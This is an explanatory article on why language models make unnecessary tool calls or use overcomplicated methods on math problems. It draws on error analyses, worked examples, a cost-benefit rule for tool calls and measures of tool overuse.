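# Overcomplicated Solutions and Unnecessary Tool Calls in Language Models

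## What it means to overcomplicate a solution with tools

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and does arithmetic the same way, by predicting the next digits. Because this is error-prone, developers often connect models to outside programs such as a calculator, a code interpreter, or algebra software. A *tool call* is a structured request from the model to one of these programs, which returns its result as text. *Tool-integrated reasoning* means solving a problem by alternating written reasoning with tool calls.

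Tools raise accuracy on many kinds of problem, but models sometimes use them on problems they could solve more simply without them. An *overcomplicated solution* has more steps or heavier methods than an available simpler one but is no more reliable. For example, a model may set up derivatives and call an equation solver when one line of algebra would be enough. *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists this pattern among the causes of failed solutions. A long solution that is right more often than the short one isn't overcomplicated, so the same code can be excessive for one model and sensible for another.

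### How a tool call works

The model never runs the tool. It only writes a request, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, and some other program carries the request out. OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks the exchange into five steps:

1. The application (the software between the user and the model) sends the model the question and a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, what it does and which arguments it accepts.
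2. The model generates either an ordinary answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and values for its arguments in a fixed format.
3. The application runs the tool with those values.
4. The application sends the result back, labelled so that the model can match it to the call.
5. The model continues from there, with a final answer or with another call.

This required format and turn-taking is called the *function-calling protocol*. In an example from Huang and colleagues, two circles of radius 1 touch each other, and a model must find how many circles of radius 3 touch both. The model placed the two small circles at (0, 0) and (2, 0), then called a tool named `solve_nonlinear_system` with the equations x² + y² = 16 and (x − 2)² + y² = 16. The tool returned two points, (1, √15) and (1, −√15). The model made three more calls to cover the other ways the circles can touch, and counted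 six circles in all.

A person can solve those equations by hand by subtracting one from the other, which leaves 4x − 4 = 0, so x = 1 and y = ±√15. The tool call wasn't a mistake, but whether it was worth making depends on how often that model gets such algebra right without tools. This is the model's *unaided accuracy*, and formal definitions of an unnecessary call start from it. Even a successful call adds at least one round trip between model and application. OpenAI also counts tool descriptions toward the limit on how much text a model can take in, and bills for them. Anthropic advises developers that tool use isn't a good fit when the model can answer from training alone.

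Tools differ in how much they can do. A calculator evaluates one arithmetic expression. A code interpreter runs a whole program, usually in Python, so it can loop, search through cases and load other software, but the model must first write code that works. A symbolic algebra tool, such as the Python library SymPy, simplifies and differentiates formulas and solves equations in exact form. It keeps √2 as √2, where ordinary numerical code would round it to a decimal such as 1.414. Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal (2025) point out in *SymCode* that this stops rounding errors from building up over many steps.

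Code interpreters and symbolic algebra tools overlap in practice, because a model with an interpreter can usually load SymPy inside it. Huang and colleagues instead gave their model a fixed menu of 26 SymPy functions and did not let it write code. The menu includes `expand_expression` and `factor_expression`, as well as more advanced functions such as `differentiate` and `find_critical_points`. Nothing in the menu encourages a model to choose the simpler function, although the instructions did remind the model that not every problem needs a tool.

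### Why models got tools

Early tools were simple. GSM8K, a 2021 collection of over 8,000 grade-school word problems, includes calculator markup in its worked solutions. In an example that *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) reproduces, Natalia sells 48/2 clips in May, and the solution puts the calculation and its result, 48/2=24, between double angle brackets. The calculator in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) relied on this markup. Whenever the model wrote a well-formed annotation, Python evaluated the expression and the software replaced the model's digits with the result, so the model didn't have to request the calculation or wait for a reply.

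In November 2022 two groups went much further and had the model write an entire program, which a Python interpreter then ran to get the answer. One group, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), gave three reasons in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* for handing the computation to an interpreter: models make arithmetic mistakes, especially with large numbers; they can't reliably solve polynomial or differential equations; and they are very inefficient at writing out repeated steps. They illustrated the last point by calculating that if each addition is correct 90% of the time, a chain of fifty additions is correct less than 1% of the time.

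*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) tested the point about large numbers directly by replacing one number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits. When Codex, an OpenAI model for code, reasoned in prose, it solved 65.6% of the original questions and 23.1% of the altered ones. When it wrote programs instead, its score fell from 72.0% to 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 pairs of questions the researchers compared, the written reasoning was nearly identical with large and small numbers, so the model had mostly understood the problem but got the arithmetic wrong.

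A calculator alone provided only a small part of the gain from running full programs. On the original GSM8K, Chen and colleagues measured 63.1% for Codex with prose alone, 65.4% with a calculator correcting its equations, and 71.6% with full programs. They attributed the calculator's limited benefit to the rigid way its results were inserted into the text. These figures explain why people built tools, but they come from models far weaker than those of 2026, so they don't show whether a current model needs a tool to compute 48/2.

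A model that writes a program in one go must plan everything before it sees any result. In *ToRA*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had models write a short piece of reasoning, then a program, then read the output and reason again, stopping when an answer appeared or after three rounds. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) credits ToRA with pioneering this approach for mathematics. With GPT-4 on MATH, a set of competition problems, the mixed format beat prose alone by 19.1 percentage points and programs alone by 9.8. The trained ToRA models averaged only 1.02 rounds of tool use per problem.

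### One problem, two routes

Here is an invented illustration. Find the largest value of

f(x, y) = (x + y)² / (x² + y²)

for real numbers x and y that are not both zero.

The *direct route*, meaning a short solution by simplification or plain reasoning without a tool, starts from the fact that (x + y)² and (x − y)² add up to 2(x² + y²). Therefore (x + y)² = 2(x² + y²) − (x − y)², and dividing by x² + y² gives

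f(x, y) = 2 − (x − y)² / (x² + y²).

The term after the minus sign is never negative, and it is zero exactly when x = y. So the maximum is 2, at x = y. This is also a complete proof, because it covers every pair x, y.

The overcomplicated solution treats the question as a calculus optimization problem. It reaches the same number as the simpler one, but any step could introduce an error.

1. **Take the two partial derivatives.** They are 2y(y² − x²)/(x² + y²)² with respect to x and 2x(x² − y²)/(x² + y²)² with respect to y. *What can go wrong:* by hand, the quotient rule invites sign errors. With a tool, the input has to follow the tool's grammar. Huang and colleagues had to instruct their model never to put a plain equals sign in an expression it passed to SymPy.

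2. **Set both derivatives to zero and solve the system.** That means y(y² − x²) = 0 and x(x² − y²) = 0. *What can go wrong:* once the model has cleared the denominators, the point (0, 0) also solves the system, although f has no value there. And if the model divides both equations by x − y to tidy them up, it throws away the line x = y, which is where the maximum lies.

3. **Interpret the solutions.** There is no short list of points to check. The system has two whole lines of critical points, x = y and x = −y, each without the origin. *What can go wrong:* a solver reports a line as a formula with a free variable in it, and a model that goes on as if it had isolated points can misread the output or drop one of the lines. Substituting gives f = 2 on the first line and f = 0 on the second.

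4. **Apply the second-derivative test.** At a point (t, t) the two pure second derivatives are both −1/t² and the mixed one is 1/t². The test looks at the product of the pure ones minus the square of the mixed one, which is 1/t⁴ − 1/t⁴ = 0, so it is inconclusive. It had to be, because f stays constant along any ray from the origin and is therefore flat in that direction. *What can go wrong:* the model may report a saddle point, or conclude that no maximum exists, or start another round of tool calls to settle the matter.

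5. **Show that a maximum exists.** Critical points are only candidates. The standard theorem guarantees a maximum for a continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and the plane without the origin is neither. *What can go wrong:* the model may skip this step, which leaves the right number without a proof. A grader that checks only the final answer won't notice.

We can fix the last step by considering only the unit circle, which is closed and bounded, because f depends only on the direction from the origin. But on the unit circle, with x = cos θ and y = sin θ, f becomes 1 + sin 2θ, whose maximum is 2, so all the earlier calculus is unnecessary.

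None of the five steps is hard for a competent solver, but the chance of an error grows with each one. If a model got each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right about 77% of the time.

### Three faults that look alike

People tend to complain that the model "overused tools" in solutions like the one above. This single complaint covers at least three faults that need different remedies.

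A *needless tool call* adds nothing because the model would have answered reliably without it. In one worked example from Gao and colleagues' prompt, Olivia starts with $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and a six-line program calculates how much she has left. The method is as simple as possible, one multiplication and one subtraction, so for a model that can do this arithmetic unaided, only the call to the interpreter is unnecessary. A model that makes such calls shows *tool overuse*.

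A model can use a *needlessly heavy method* without calling any tool. The clearest evidence comes from *Creativity or Brute Force?* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which collected 242 mathematical and 236 logical brainteasers that can often be solved either by a short insight or by brute force, meaning working through the possible cases. Few studies compare short and long routes in this way. The models often found the insight, but they sometimes used brute force when a more efficient solution existed. When a prompt explicitly discouraged brute force, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 on the mathematical puzzles was unchanged at 79.6%. That fits the idea that brute force is often slow rather than wrong, though the prompt may have failed to change how the model worked.

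In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model used an elaborate method, again without tools, and got the wrong answer. The problem gives a frog's weight as 50 pounds, relates four other animals to it, and asks for the total including a 20-pound container. The model, which the researchers had trained on tool-based solutions rewritten as prose, assigned a variable to each animal, wrote out a set of equations and answered 270. Before that training, the same model worked through the animals one at a time and got the correct answer, 260. The researchers blame overcomplication. But the model made its error by misreading the problem, taking the bird to be 20 pounds lighter than the snake instead of the frog, which could also happen in a short solution.

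A *wrong choice of tool* occurs when the problem does need a tool but the model picks one that doesn't fit. Huang and colleagues describe a model that called a general equation solver for a problem that needed Lagrange multipliers, a method for finding the best value of a quantity under a constraint. The model needed a more suitable tool, and making fewer calls would not have helped.

The faults can occur together. Taking the heavy route to the inequality with SymPy involves both needless calls and a needlessly complicated method. Removing SymPy would eliminate only the calls, because the model could still differentiate by hand, with more slips than before. Published error categories don't always separate these faults. Gou and colleagues put 10% of the failures they sampled under "Inappropriate Tool Use", which they define as incorrect use of tools, especially on problems that libraries can't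 solve directly. That could include both a badly chosen tool and an unnecessary call.

### When the heavy method is the right one

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) uses two examples to show when code is a practical necessity. One is a system of 1,000 linear equations. The other is a problem that requires a separate check on each of the first ten million whole numbers, with no known pattern that would shorten the work. A loop of a few dozen tokens can do these checks. Written out in prose, they take an amount of text proportional to their number, while the program stays about the same length. So for any limit on a model's output, some problems are too large to work through in prose but can still be solved with a program that fits within the limit.

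Lin and Xu compare a program only with a written-out version of *the same algorithm*, so a program can be better in their comparison and still be overcomplicated if a different method is shorter. To add the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000,000, a loop is better than ten million written additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 50,000,005,000,000 in one line without a loop.

A shorter solution is only useful if the model can carry it out. One test problem in *SymCode* gives a triangle ABC with AB = 4, BC = 6 and AC = 8, with squares ABQR and BCST built outside the triangle, and asks for the distance QT. The law of cosines gives a short solution. The angle at B has cosine (16 + 36 − 64)/48 = −1/4. The angle between BQ and BT is 180° minus that angle, so its cosine is 1/4, and QT² = 16 + 36 − 2·4·6·(1/4) = 40, which makes QT = 2√10. The model instead wrote a SymPy script of some sixty lines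 that placed the triangle in coordinates, solved two quadratic equations for the point C, built both squares vertex by vertex and checked the result. The script printed the correct answer, while two attempts in prose, under different prompting methods, both gave wrong ones. A single problem can't establish which approach is more reliable for a given model, but in this case the longer solution was justified.

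## What analyses of failed solutions show

Researchers often study a model's mistakes by reading its failed solutions and sorting them into types. Huang and colleagues sorted the failed solutions of a model with algebra tools into ten types, including "Overcomplicated Calculation." A solution gets this label when a reader judges that a simpler one was available. The researchers didn't test whether the model would have got the right answer by the simpler route.

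### The system that produced the failures

The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It could call 26 SymPy functions, which covered simplification, equation solving, inequalities, polynomials, calculus, critical points and linear algebra. Each function took text and returned a result or an error message. Two of them handled inequalities, so the model could use a tool on an inequality without using calculus.

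The model first wrote a plan. The prompt instructed it to include the tools it would use and explain why it needed each one and what it expected back. The model then carried out the plan step by step, either reasoning in prose or calling a tool, with instructions to reflect on each result and revise the plan. The system allowed up to five retries for a failed call, with a 30-second limit on each, and stopped after 15 steps if the model had no final answer.

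Huang and colleagues argue that planning discourages premature tool calls. Planning may also have encouraged unnecessary calls, even though the model was reminded that tools were optional, because a model that has to list the tools it will use is likely to list some.

The researchers compared this system with the same model reasoning in prose on 50 random problems from each of six MATH categories, all at Level 5, the hardest level.

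| Category | Prose only | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate Algebra | 20% | 36% |
| Precalculus | 18% | 28% |
| Algebra | 70% | 80% |
| Counting & Probability | 50% | 54% |
| Number Theory | 54% | 62% |
| Prealgebra | 58% | 66% |

Over all six categories, the model solved 163 of 300 problems with tools and 135 without. The samples are small, so the four-point gain in Counting & Probability is only two problems. Some of the improvement may also come from the planning and reflection, which the prose-only model didn't have. But newer models benefit from algebra software too. Snopov and Magai (2026), in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, gave fifteen of them access to SageMath, a much larger algebra system, for 133 research-level problems. All fifteen solved more problems with it, and the average gain was 9.7 percentage points.

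### Ten types of error

The error analysis covers Intermediate Algebra and Precalculus, where the model with tools failed 68 of 100 problems. Huang and colleagues group their ten error types by whether the error involves tool use.

| Type | Group | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of Tool | Tool use | The model picked an unsuitable tool when the toolkit could have solved the problem. |
| Error in Tool Usage | Tool use | It picked the right function but gave it bad input, such as degrees instead of radians. |
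| Did Not Use Tool | Tool use | It did the algebra by hand and made a slip. |
| Did Not Follow Tool Output | Tool use | It received a valid result, then ignored or misread it. |
| Lack of Tool | Tool use | The menu had no function for the job, such as counting arrangements. |
| Precision Loss | Tool use | It answered 5.999, or a complex number close to 6, when the answer was exactly 6. |
| Tool Limitation | Tool use | SymPy couldn't solve the equation. |
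| Overcomplicated Calculation | No tool use | It used a complex method where a simple one would have worked. |
| Mistake in Reasoning | No tool use | It made a logical error, such as choosing 5π/4 as an angle between 3π/4 and π. |
| Evaluation Error | No tool use | It found the right answer but put it in the wrong format. |

In the example of an overcomplicated calculation, the model differentiated and treated a problem about inequality constraints as an optimization problem, when direct simplification would have solved it. The five-step solution to (x + y)²/(x² + y²) above is similar. Huang and colleagues classify overcomplicated calculations as errors without tool use, but they also write that such calculations introduce unnecessary tool calls. The classification makes sense if the fault is the choice of method and the extra calls merely follow from it. However, a count of tool-related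 failures would then omit these cases and include those where the model failed because it never called a tool.

Some of the other errors need the opposite correction. When the model made a mistake simplifying by hand, it should have called a tool. When it used a general equation solver on a problem that called for Lagrange multipliers, it arguably needed more calculus. The menu has no function for Lagrange multipliers, so the model would have had to differentiate, write down the conditions for a constrained maximum, and solve them. Students usually meet both subjects before calculus, so this problem may also have an elementary solution. An instruction to avoid derivatives would have helped with the inequality but could have made this problem harder.

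The boundaries between the types are also blurry. As an example of a tool limitation, Huang and colleagues give the equation 9x³ − 20x = 8√2, for which SymPy returned no exact real root. They suggest that a more advanced program such as WolframAlpha could handle it. But substituting x = a√2 and dividing by 2√2 gives 9a³ − 10a − 4 = 0, which factors as

(3a + 2)(3a² − 2a − 2) = 0.

One root is x = −2√2/3, and the quadratic formula gives the other two. This failure could equally count as a missed simplification.

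### A correct answer that took four solver calls

An analysis of failures leaves out solutions that are needlessly long but correct. The circle problem from the previous section may be one of these. If a circle of radius 3 touches a circle of radius 1, their centres are 4 apart when the small circle is outside the large one and 2 apart when it is inside. With two small circles, there are four combinations of distances. The model called the equation solver once for each combination before interpreting any of the results, and found the coordinates of six centres.

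The question is only how many circles there are, so the coordinates aren't needed. The centres of the two small circles are 2 apart and form a triangle with the centre of the new circle. If each side of the triangle is shorter than the other two combined, there are two possible positions for the new centre, which are mirror images. If one side equals the other two combined, the triangle is flat and there is only one position.

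| Distances from the new centre | Comparison with the separation of 2 | Positions | Solver's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 < 4 + 2, an ordinary triangle | 2 | (1, ±√15) |
| 4 and 2 | 4 = 2 + 2, a flat triangle | 1 | (4, 0) |
| 2 and 4 | 4 = 2 + 2, a flat triangle | 1 | (−2, 0) |
| 2 and 2 | 2 < 2 + 2, an ordinary triangle | 2 | (1, ±√3) |

This also gives six circles, without solving any equations. Huang and colleagues present the trace to illustrate how their system works, and they don't call it overcomplicated. A version of the shortcut appears elsewhere in their paper. To make training data, they had a model rewrite each tool call as a written derivation. The derivation for the distances 4 and 2 solves the equations by hand, then notes that the separation equals the difference between the distances, so there can be only one point. That model could evidently make the comparison,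 but used it only to confirm algebra it had already done. The researchers didn't measure how reliably the solving model would count circles this way, so the four calls may still have been worth making.

Some lists of errors deliberately exclude answers that are correct but suboptimal. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) adapts a list of seven kinds of student error and drops two, "quality gap" and "lack of innovation", because they describe such answers.

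*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) compares only correct solutions, rather than failed ones, using 382 competition problems. For one measure, a language model judged how well each solution avoided brute-force algebra, case checking and other heavy calculation. Another measure was how much text a model could cut from a solution without changing the argument. Most of the quality measures were only weakly correlated with accuracy, so a model that solves more problems doesn't necessarily write better solutions. Prompting changed how concise or calculation-heavy the solutions were, but it often moderately reduced correctness, so telling a model to calculate less may not make it more accurate.

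### Integrals that ran out of space

Long solutions can also fail by not finishing. In *INTEGRALBENCH*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested nine models without tools on 317 graduate-level definite integrals. Even with the output limit set to each model's maximum, some solutions reached it before producing an answer. The researchers attribute this to overly complex solution paths and poor planning.

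Their full example doesn't fit this explanation well. The integral contains a Bessel function applied to the fourth root of x(2 − x). The model substituted x = 2t, expanded the function as a series and integrated it term by term. It found no closed form, so it started adding up the terms numerically and ran out of space. But several lines earlier, when raising the fourth root to the power 2k + 1, it had written the exponent as k + 1/2 instead of k/2 + 1/4. It also dropped a factor that depends on k. Without these mistakes, each term simplifies to 2√2/(2k + 2)!, and the series adds up to 2√2(cosh 1 − 1), or about 1.536. The method was sound, but the algebra mistakes made the solution long, and the answer would have been wrong even if the model had had space to finish.

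In another failure, a model repeatedly wrote out 2 raised to the power (k + 1)/2 + k/2 + 1 and never simplified the exponent to k + 3/2, which takes one line.

The most common failure was a correct formula with a wrong numerical value. GPT-4.1 gave a correct formula in at least one of three attempts for 47.0% of the integrals, but a correct number for only 26.8%. In one example, a model correctly reduced an integral to (16E − 15K)/8, where E and K are values of two standard functions called elliptic integrals. It then used a wrong value for E and answered 0.0686 instead of about 0.0990. A single call to a numerical library would have prevented this error.

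### Frequency and cause

The 68 failures that Huang and colleagues analysed can't show how often other models overcomplicate solutions, because they come from one small model, two school subjects and a fixed set of functions whose gaps caused some of the errors. Even for a single model, the mix of errors can differ greatly between benchmarks. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports one trained model's errors on GSM8K and on AIME, a hard high-school competition. Failures to use a needed tool made up 91.6% of its errors on one benchmark and 26.5% on the other.

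Overcomplication is also harder to count than some other kinds of waste. *ToolMATH* (2026) has a category for repeated calls to the same tool with the same arguments, which anyone can identify from the record. To call a solution overcomplicated, an analyst has to know a simpler one and judge that the model could have carried it out.

*PruneTIR* (2026) found that solutions with wrong answers contained more failed tool calls than solutions with right answers, both in number and as a share of all calls. The paper suggests that accumulated failed calls may degrade the model's reasoning. But a difficult problem can lead to both failed calls and a wrong answer, so the correlation doesn't establish that the failed calls caused the error.

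Among the models that Snopov and Magai tested with tools, GPT-5.5 solved the most problems (75.2%) and used the fewest tokens. MiniMax-M3 used sixteen times as many tokens per problem, and its success rate was 19.6 percentage points lower. Long calculations may have caused MiniMax-M3's errors, or it may have kept calculating because it was stuck.

Sometimes the extra work clearly comes after the mistake. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) describes models that receive a correct result from a tool, ignore it in favour of their own reasoning and answer wrongly. This behaviour accounted for at least 15% of errors in every combination of four models and four datasets. After ignoring the result, the models often generated redundant reasoning or made more tool calls. Removing the extra calls from those solutions would have saved computation but not corrected the original mistake.

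## When a tool call is worth making

A tool call costs time and computation, so it should raise the chance of a right answer by enough to justify them. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, derive a rule for how much is enough. They consider a model that can either answer unaided or call a tool first, and give each option a value:

value = R × (chance of a right answer) − λ × (cost)

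Here R is the worth of a right answer. The cost can be a number of tool calls, tokens or seconds, and λ (lambda) is the price of one unit of it. Calling the tool is the better option when

R × P(tool) − λ × C(tool) > R × P(unaided) − λ × C(unaided),

where P is the chance of a right answer and C is the cost. Putting the chances on one side and the costs on the other, then dividing by R, gives

P(tool) − P(unaided) > (λ/R) × (C(tool) − C(unaided)).

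In other words, the gain in accuracy has to exceed the added cost multiplied by λ/R.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and each tool call deducts 0.05. One call is then worth making only if it raises accuracy by more than 5 percentage points, and five calls only if they raise it by more than 25. If a model is right 60% of the time unaided and 90% of the time with two calls, the calls add 0.30 to its average score and deduct 0.10. But if it is already right 97% of the time, no call is worth making, because accuracy can rise by only 3 points. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) state in *To Call or Not to Call* that, in general, a tool can't improve a model's score by more than the model falls short without it.

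The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a right answer is worth 10 instead of 1, the same call only has to raise the chance of a right answer by half a percentage point. The figure of 0.05 comes from a training experiment by Zeng and colleagues, which used a different reward scale. A right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, and they deducted 0.05 per call from right answers only. Since a right answer was worth 2 more than a wrong one, the threshold was at most 2.5 percentage points.

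A tool call can even reduce the total number of tokens a model uses. If solving a problem unaided would take thousands of tokens of written arithmetic and a call takes fifty, the tool is worth using even if accuracy stays the same. Counting only the number of calls leaves out this saving. If a developer sets a maximum number of calls instead of a penalty for each one, Wu and colleagues point out that the best policy is to use them on the questions with the largest gains.

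### When calls cost nothing

Zeng and colleagues argue that tool overuse is rational for a model whose training doesn't penalize tool calls. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, λ and the threshold are both zero. A call is then worth making even if it raises the chance of a right answer by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

This explains calls with a tiny benefit, but it can't by itself explain calls that lower accuracy. Even when λ is zero, the gain has to be positive, so a call that cuts the chance of a right answer from 95% to 90% is a mistake. Such losses occurred in the same paper, where access to tools lowered average accuracy on questions the models could mostly answer unaided.

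One explanation, which Zeng and colleagues also propose, is that the model misjudges its chances of being right with and without the tool. Suppose it is right 95% of the time unaided and 90% with the tool, but it estimates these chances at 70% and 99%. By those estimates, the call would raise its accuracy by 29 points, but it actually lowers it by 5. Underestimating its unaided accuracy would be enough to cause the mistake, since even a correct estimate of 90% with the tool is higher than 70%.

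A model can also judge correctly whether it needs a tool and then fail to act on that judgement. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked in models' internal activations for signs that a tool was needed. They concluded that most of the mismatch between need and behaviour arises between recognising the need and acting on it.

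Ignoring cost can still contribute to harmful calls if the model can't tell easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a tool raises accuracy by 30 points on the hardest fifth of questions and lowers it by 2 points on the rest. Always calling it raises average accuracy by 4.4 points, so training that rewards only right answers would favour always calling over never calling. Calling it only on the hard questions would raise average accuracy by 6 points, but the model would have to know which ones they are.

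### Choosing among several routes

The rule as stated compares one solution that uses a tool with one that doesn't. Most problems have more than two solutions, and leaving out the best one can make a poor one look justified. Here are four ways a model might find the maximum of (x + y)²/(x² + y²), the example from the first section, with made-up accuracies and a penalty of 0.05 per call.

| Route | Chance of a right answer | Calls | Value |
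|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify the formula | 96% | 0 | 0.96 |
| Simplify, then check the result with a tool | 98% | 1 | 0.93 |
| Do the calculus by hand | 65% | 0 | 0.65 |
| Do the calculus with an equation solver | 90% | 4 | 0.70 |

Simplifying the formula is more accurate than either calculus solution and needs no tool calls. Between the two calculus solutions, the one with the solver is better, because the solver adds 25 points and the penalty for using it is 20.

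When several routes are available, the model should choose the one with the highest value. An overcomplicated solution is a route that carries a larger penalty than another available route and is no more likely to be right. It can't be the best choice for any values of λ and R, as long as calls carry a penalty. The solver route in the table is overcomplicated. Simplifying and then checking is not overcomplicated, because the check makes the answer slightly more reliable. It becomes the best route once the penalty per call is below 2 points.

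A route's accuracy has to include the chance that the model finds it. If the model spots the simplification only half the time and otherwise fails, that route succeeds 48% of the time, and the equation solver becomes the best choice at this price. Comparing a model's accuracy with and without tools can't show which route is best in such cases, because it doesn't measure how well the model would have done by a shorter route.

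### How errors build up

As in the calculus solution from the first section, the chance of an error grows with each step. With 97% accuracy per step, a five-step solution is right 0.97⁵ ≈ 86% of the time. With 98% accuracy per step, a two-step solution is right 0.98² ≈ 96% of the time. The two-step solution is right 10 percentage points more often, although its accuracy per step is only one point higher.

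This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never notices them. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that independence is doubtful for a language model because it draws on its own earlier text at every step. Errors might occur together, for example when one misreading spoils everything that follows. In the extreme case where the same attempts fail at every step, the five-step solution is right 97% of the time and the two-step solution 98%, so the shorter one has almost no advantage. If errors never coincide, the five-step solution is right 85% of the time, close to the result for independent errors.

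Checks and retries can make a bigger difference. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a procedure that checks each step, keeps the first result that passes, and tries again after a rejection. It completes every step correctly with a probability of at least

[(1 − rᵏ)(1 − w)]ⁿ,

where n is the number of steps, k is the number of attempts allowed per step, r is the chance that the check rejects an attempt, and w is the share of accepted results that are wrong. In their example, a solution has 100 steps with up to 12 attempts each. The check rejects half of all attempts, and at most 0.02% of the results it accepts are wrong. The solution is then right more than 95.6% of the time, about as often as the unchecked two-step solution above, and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average.

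Retries don't help with wrong results that pass the check, because more attempts make rᵏ smaller but leave w unchanged. The analysis also assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that has misread a problem may well misread it again.

Suppose a check catches 80% of wrong results, never rejects a right one, and allows one retry. It would raise the five-step solution from 86% to about 97%, slightly better than the two-step solution without a check. But the same check would raise the two-step solution to about 99%. With the same check available to both, the longer solution is more accurate only if its errors are easier to catch. Tool errors sometimes are, because a badly formed call usually produces an error message, while a mistake in written algebra looks like any other line. But a well-formed call containing the wrong equation returns a result that looks normal.

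The shorter solution can also be less accurate when its arithmetic is hard. If the two-step solution includes a multiplication that the model gets right only 60% of the time, the whole solution is right about 59% of the time, far less often than five easy steps with a calculator. Wu and colleagues tested an extreme case by asking models to square numbers of up to 40 digits. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, called a calculator on 97% of the problems and scored 99%. When the researchers limited it to calls on 20% of the problems, it scored 30%.

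The calculator had the opposite effect on Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model from Meta. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with large numbers, the model scored 2% when it called the calculator on 97% of the questions and 14% when it called it on 20%. It often failed to make use of the calculator even on questions it couldn't answer without it. Hard arithmetic justifies a call only if the model can write the right expression and use the result.

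### What tools make possible

Lin and Xu also prove that a tool can give a model answers that it would almost never produce without one. Their proof uses a *random oracle*, an imaginary device that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and the same string whenever that input is repeated. Suppose the task is to give the string for a particular input. A model with access to the oracle can look it up, but a model without access has to guess, and its guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ, or about one in a million for 20 bits.

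The other half of the proof shows that adding a tool doesn't reduce what the model can do, because the model can always ignore the tool and write what it would have written anyway. But a real model may behave differently once a tool is available, and it can then lose accuracy on questions it used to answer correctly.

Ordinary mathematics also differs from a random oracle, because a model that can't guess a product can still work it out digit by digit. Doing so takes more text and gives the model more chances to make a mistake. For mathematical problems, the argument from length therefore fits the real choice between a tool and plain reasoning better than the argument from guessing does.

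Lin and Xu tested how many more problems a model can solve with a tool by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, 256 attempts at each of 512 hard competition problems. A version trained to use Python solved some problems that the plain version never did, and these made up 15.4% of the set. Only the plain version solved another 1.8%. The Python version led by about 9 points even on problems that seemed to depend more on insight than computation.

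Some of that lead may come from extra training that the plain version didn't have. Also, a problem counts as solved if at least one of 256 attempts is right, while the decision rule depends on how often a single attempt succeeds. More calls didn't always help. When the researchers trained the model to use code earlier, the average number of code runs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3 on one competition, with no clear change in accuracy. With a penalty of 0.05 per run, the two extra runs would mean a loss of 10 points.

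### Defining an unnecessary call

To count unnecessary calls, researchers have to decide which questions a model could have answered unaided. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, define the *tool overuse rate* as

O = αβ,

where α is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly without tools, and β is the share of those questions on which it calls a tool when it has the option. If a model can answer 800 out of 1,000 questions unaided and calls a tool on 400 of the 800, then α = 0.8, β = 0.5 and O = 0.4.

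A weaker model that can answer only 400 questions without a tool, but calls one on all 400, also has an overuse rate of 0.4. It never skips an unnecessary call, while the stronger model skips half of them. O measures the share of questions with a wasted call, and β better measures how well a model avoids unnecessary calls.

A single attempt without tools is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because the model may answer correctly by luck or make a rare mistake. Zeng and colleagues have the model try each question eight times and call the question simple if at least half the answers are right. They treat tool calls on simple questions as a sign of overuse. Cheng and colleagues use ten attempts and count a tool as unnecessary only if all ten answers are right.

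These tests can give very different results for the same question. The table shows how likely a question is to count as not needing a tool, assuming independent attempts.

| Unaided accuracy | One attempt, right | Eight attempts, at least four right | Ten attempts, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 64% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 99% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | over 99.9% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | over 99.9% | 90% |

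If a model answers a question correctly half the time without a tool, a tool could raise its accuracy by as much as 50 percentage points, yet the question will usually count as simple under the eight-attempt test. Few of the simple questions seem to have been this borderline. Zeng and colleagues tested three groups of models on GSM8K, and each group averaged at least 93% accuracy on simple questions without tools.

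The ten-attempt test has the opposite problem. A question that a model answers correctly 95% of the time without a tool fails the test 40% of the time, and answering it without a tool then counts as tool underuse. But a call could add at most 5 points of accuracy, which isn't enough to justify it if each call carries a penalty of 0.05. Findings of overuse are more convincing under this test, and Qwen3-8B still made unnecessary calls on 38% of arithmetic problems. Rates from studies that use different tests aren't comparable.

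A model's accuracy without a tool also doesn't show whether the tool would help. Wu and colleagues therefore separate *need* from *utility*. A model needs help when its unaided score is below an acceptable level, and a tool's utility is the score with the tool minus the score without it. Llama-3.2-3B needed help with large numbers, but the calculator improved its score little or not at all.

Measuring a tool's utility from one attempt with it and one without mixes real differences with luck. If a model is right 90% of the time either way, and the attempts are independent, the tool will appear to help on 9% of questions and to hurt on another 9%. This makes it hard to say how much a model could gain from better decisions about when to use the tool. In a test with web search, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without the tool, 0.86 with it, and 0.94 when the researchers picked the better option for each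 question afterwards. GPT-5.5 ran at a setting that makes its answers vary between attempts, so some of the rise to 0.94 may be luck.

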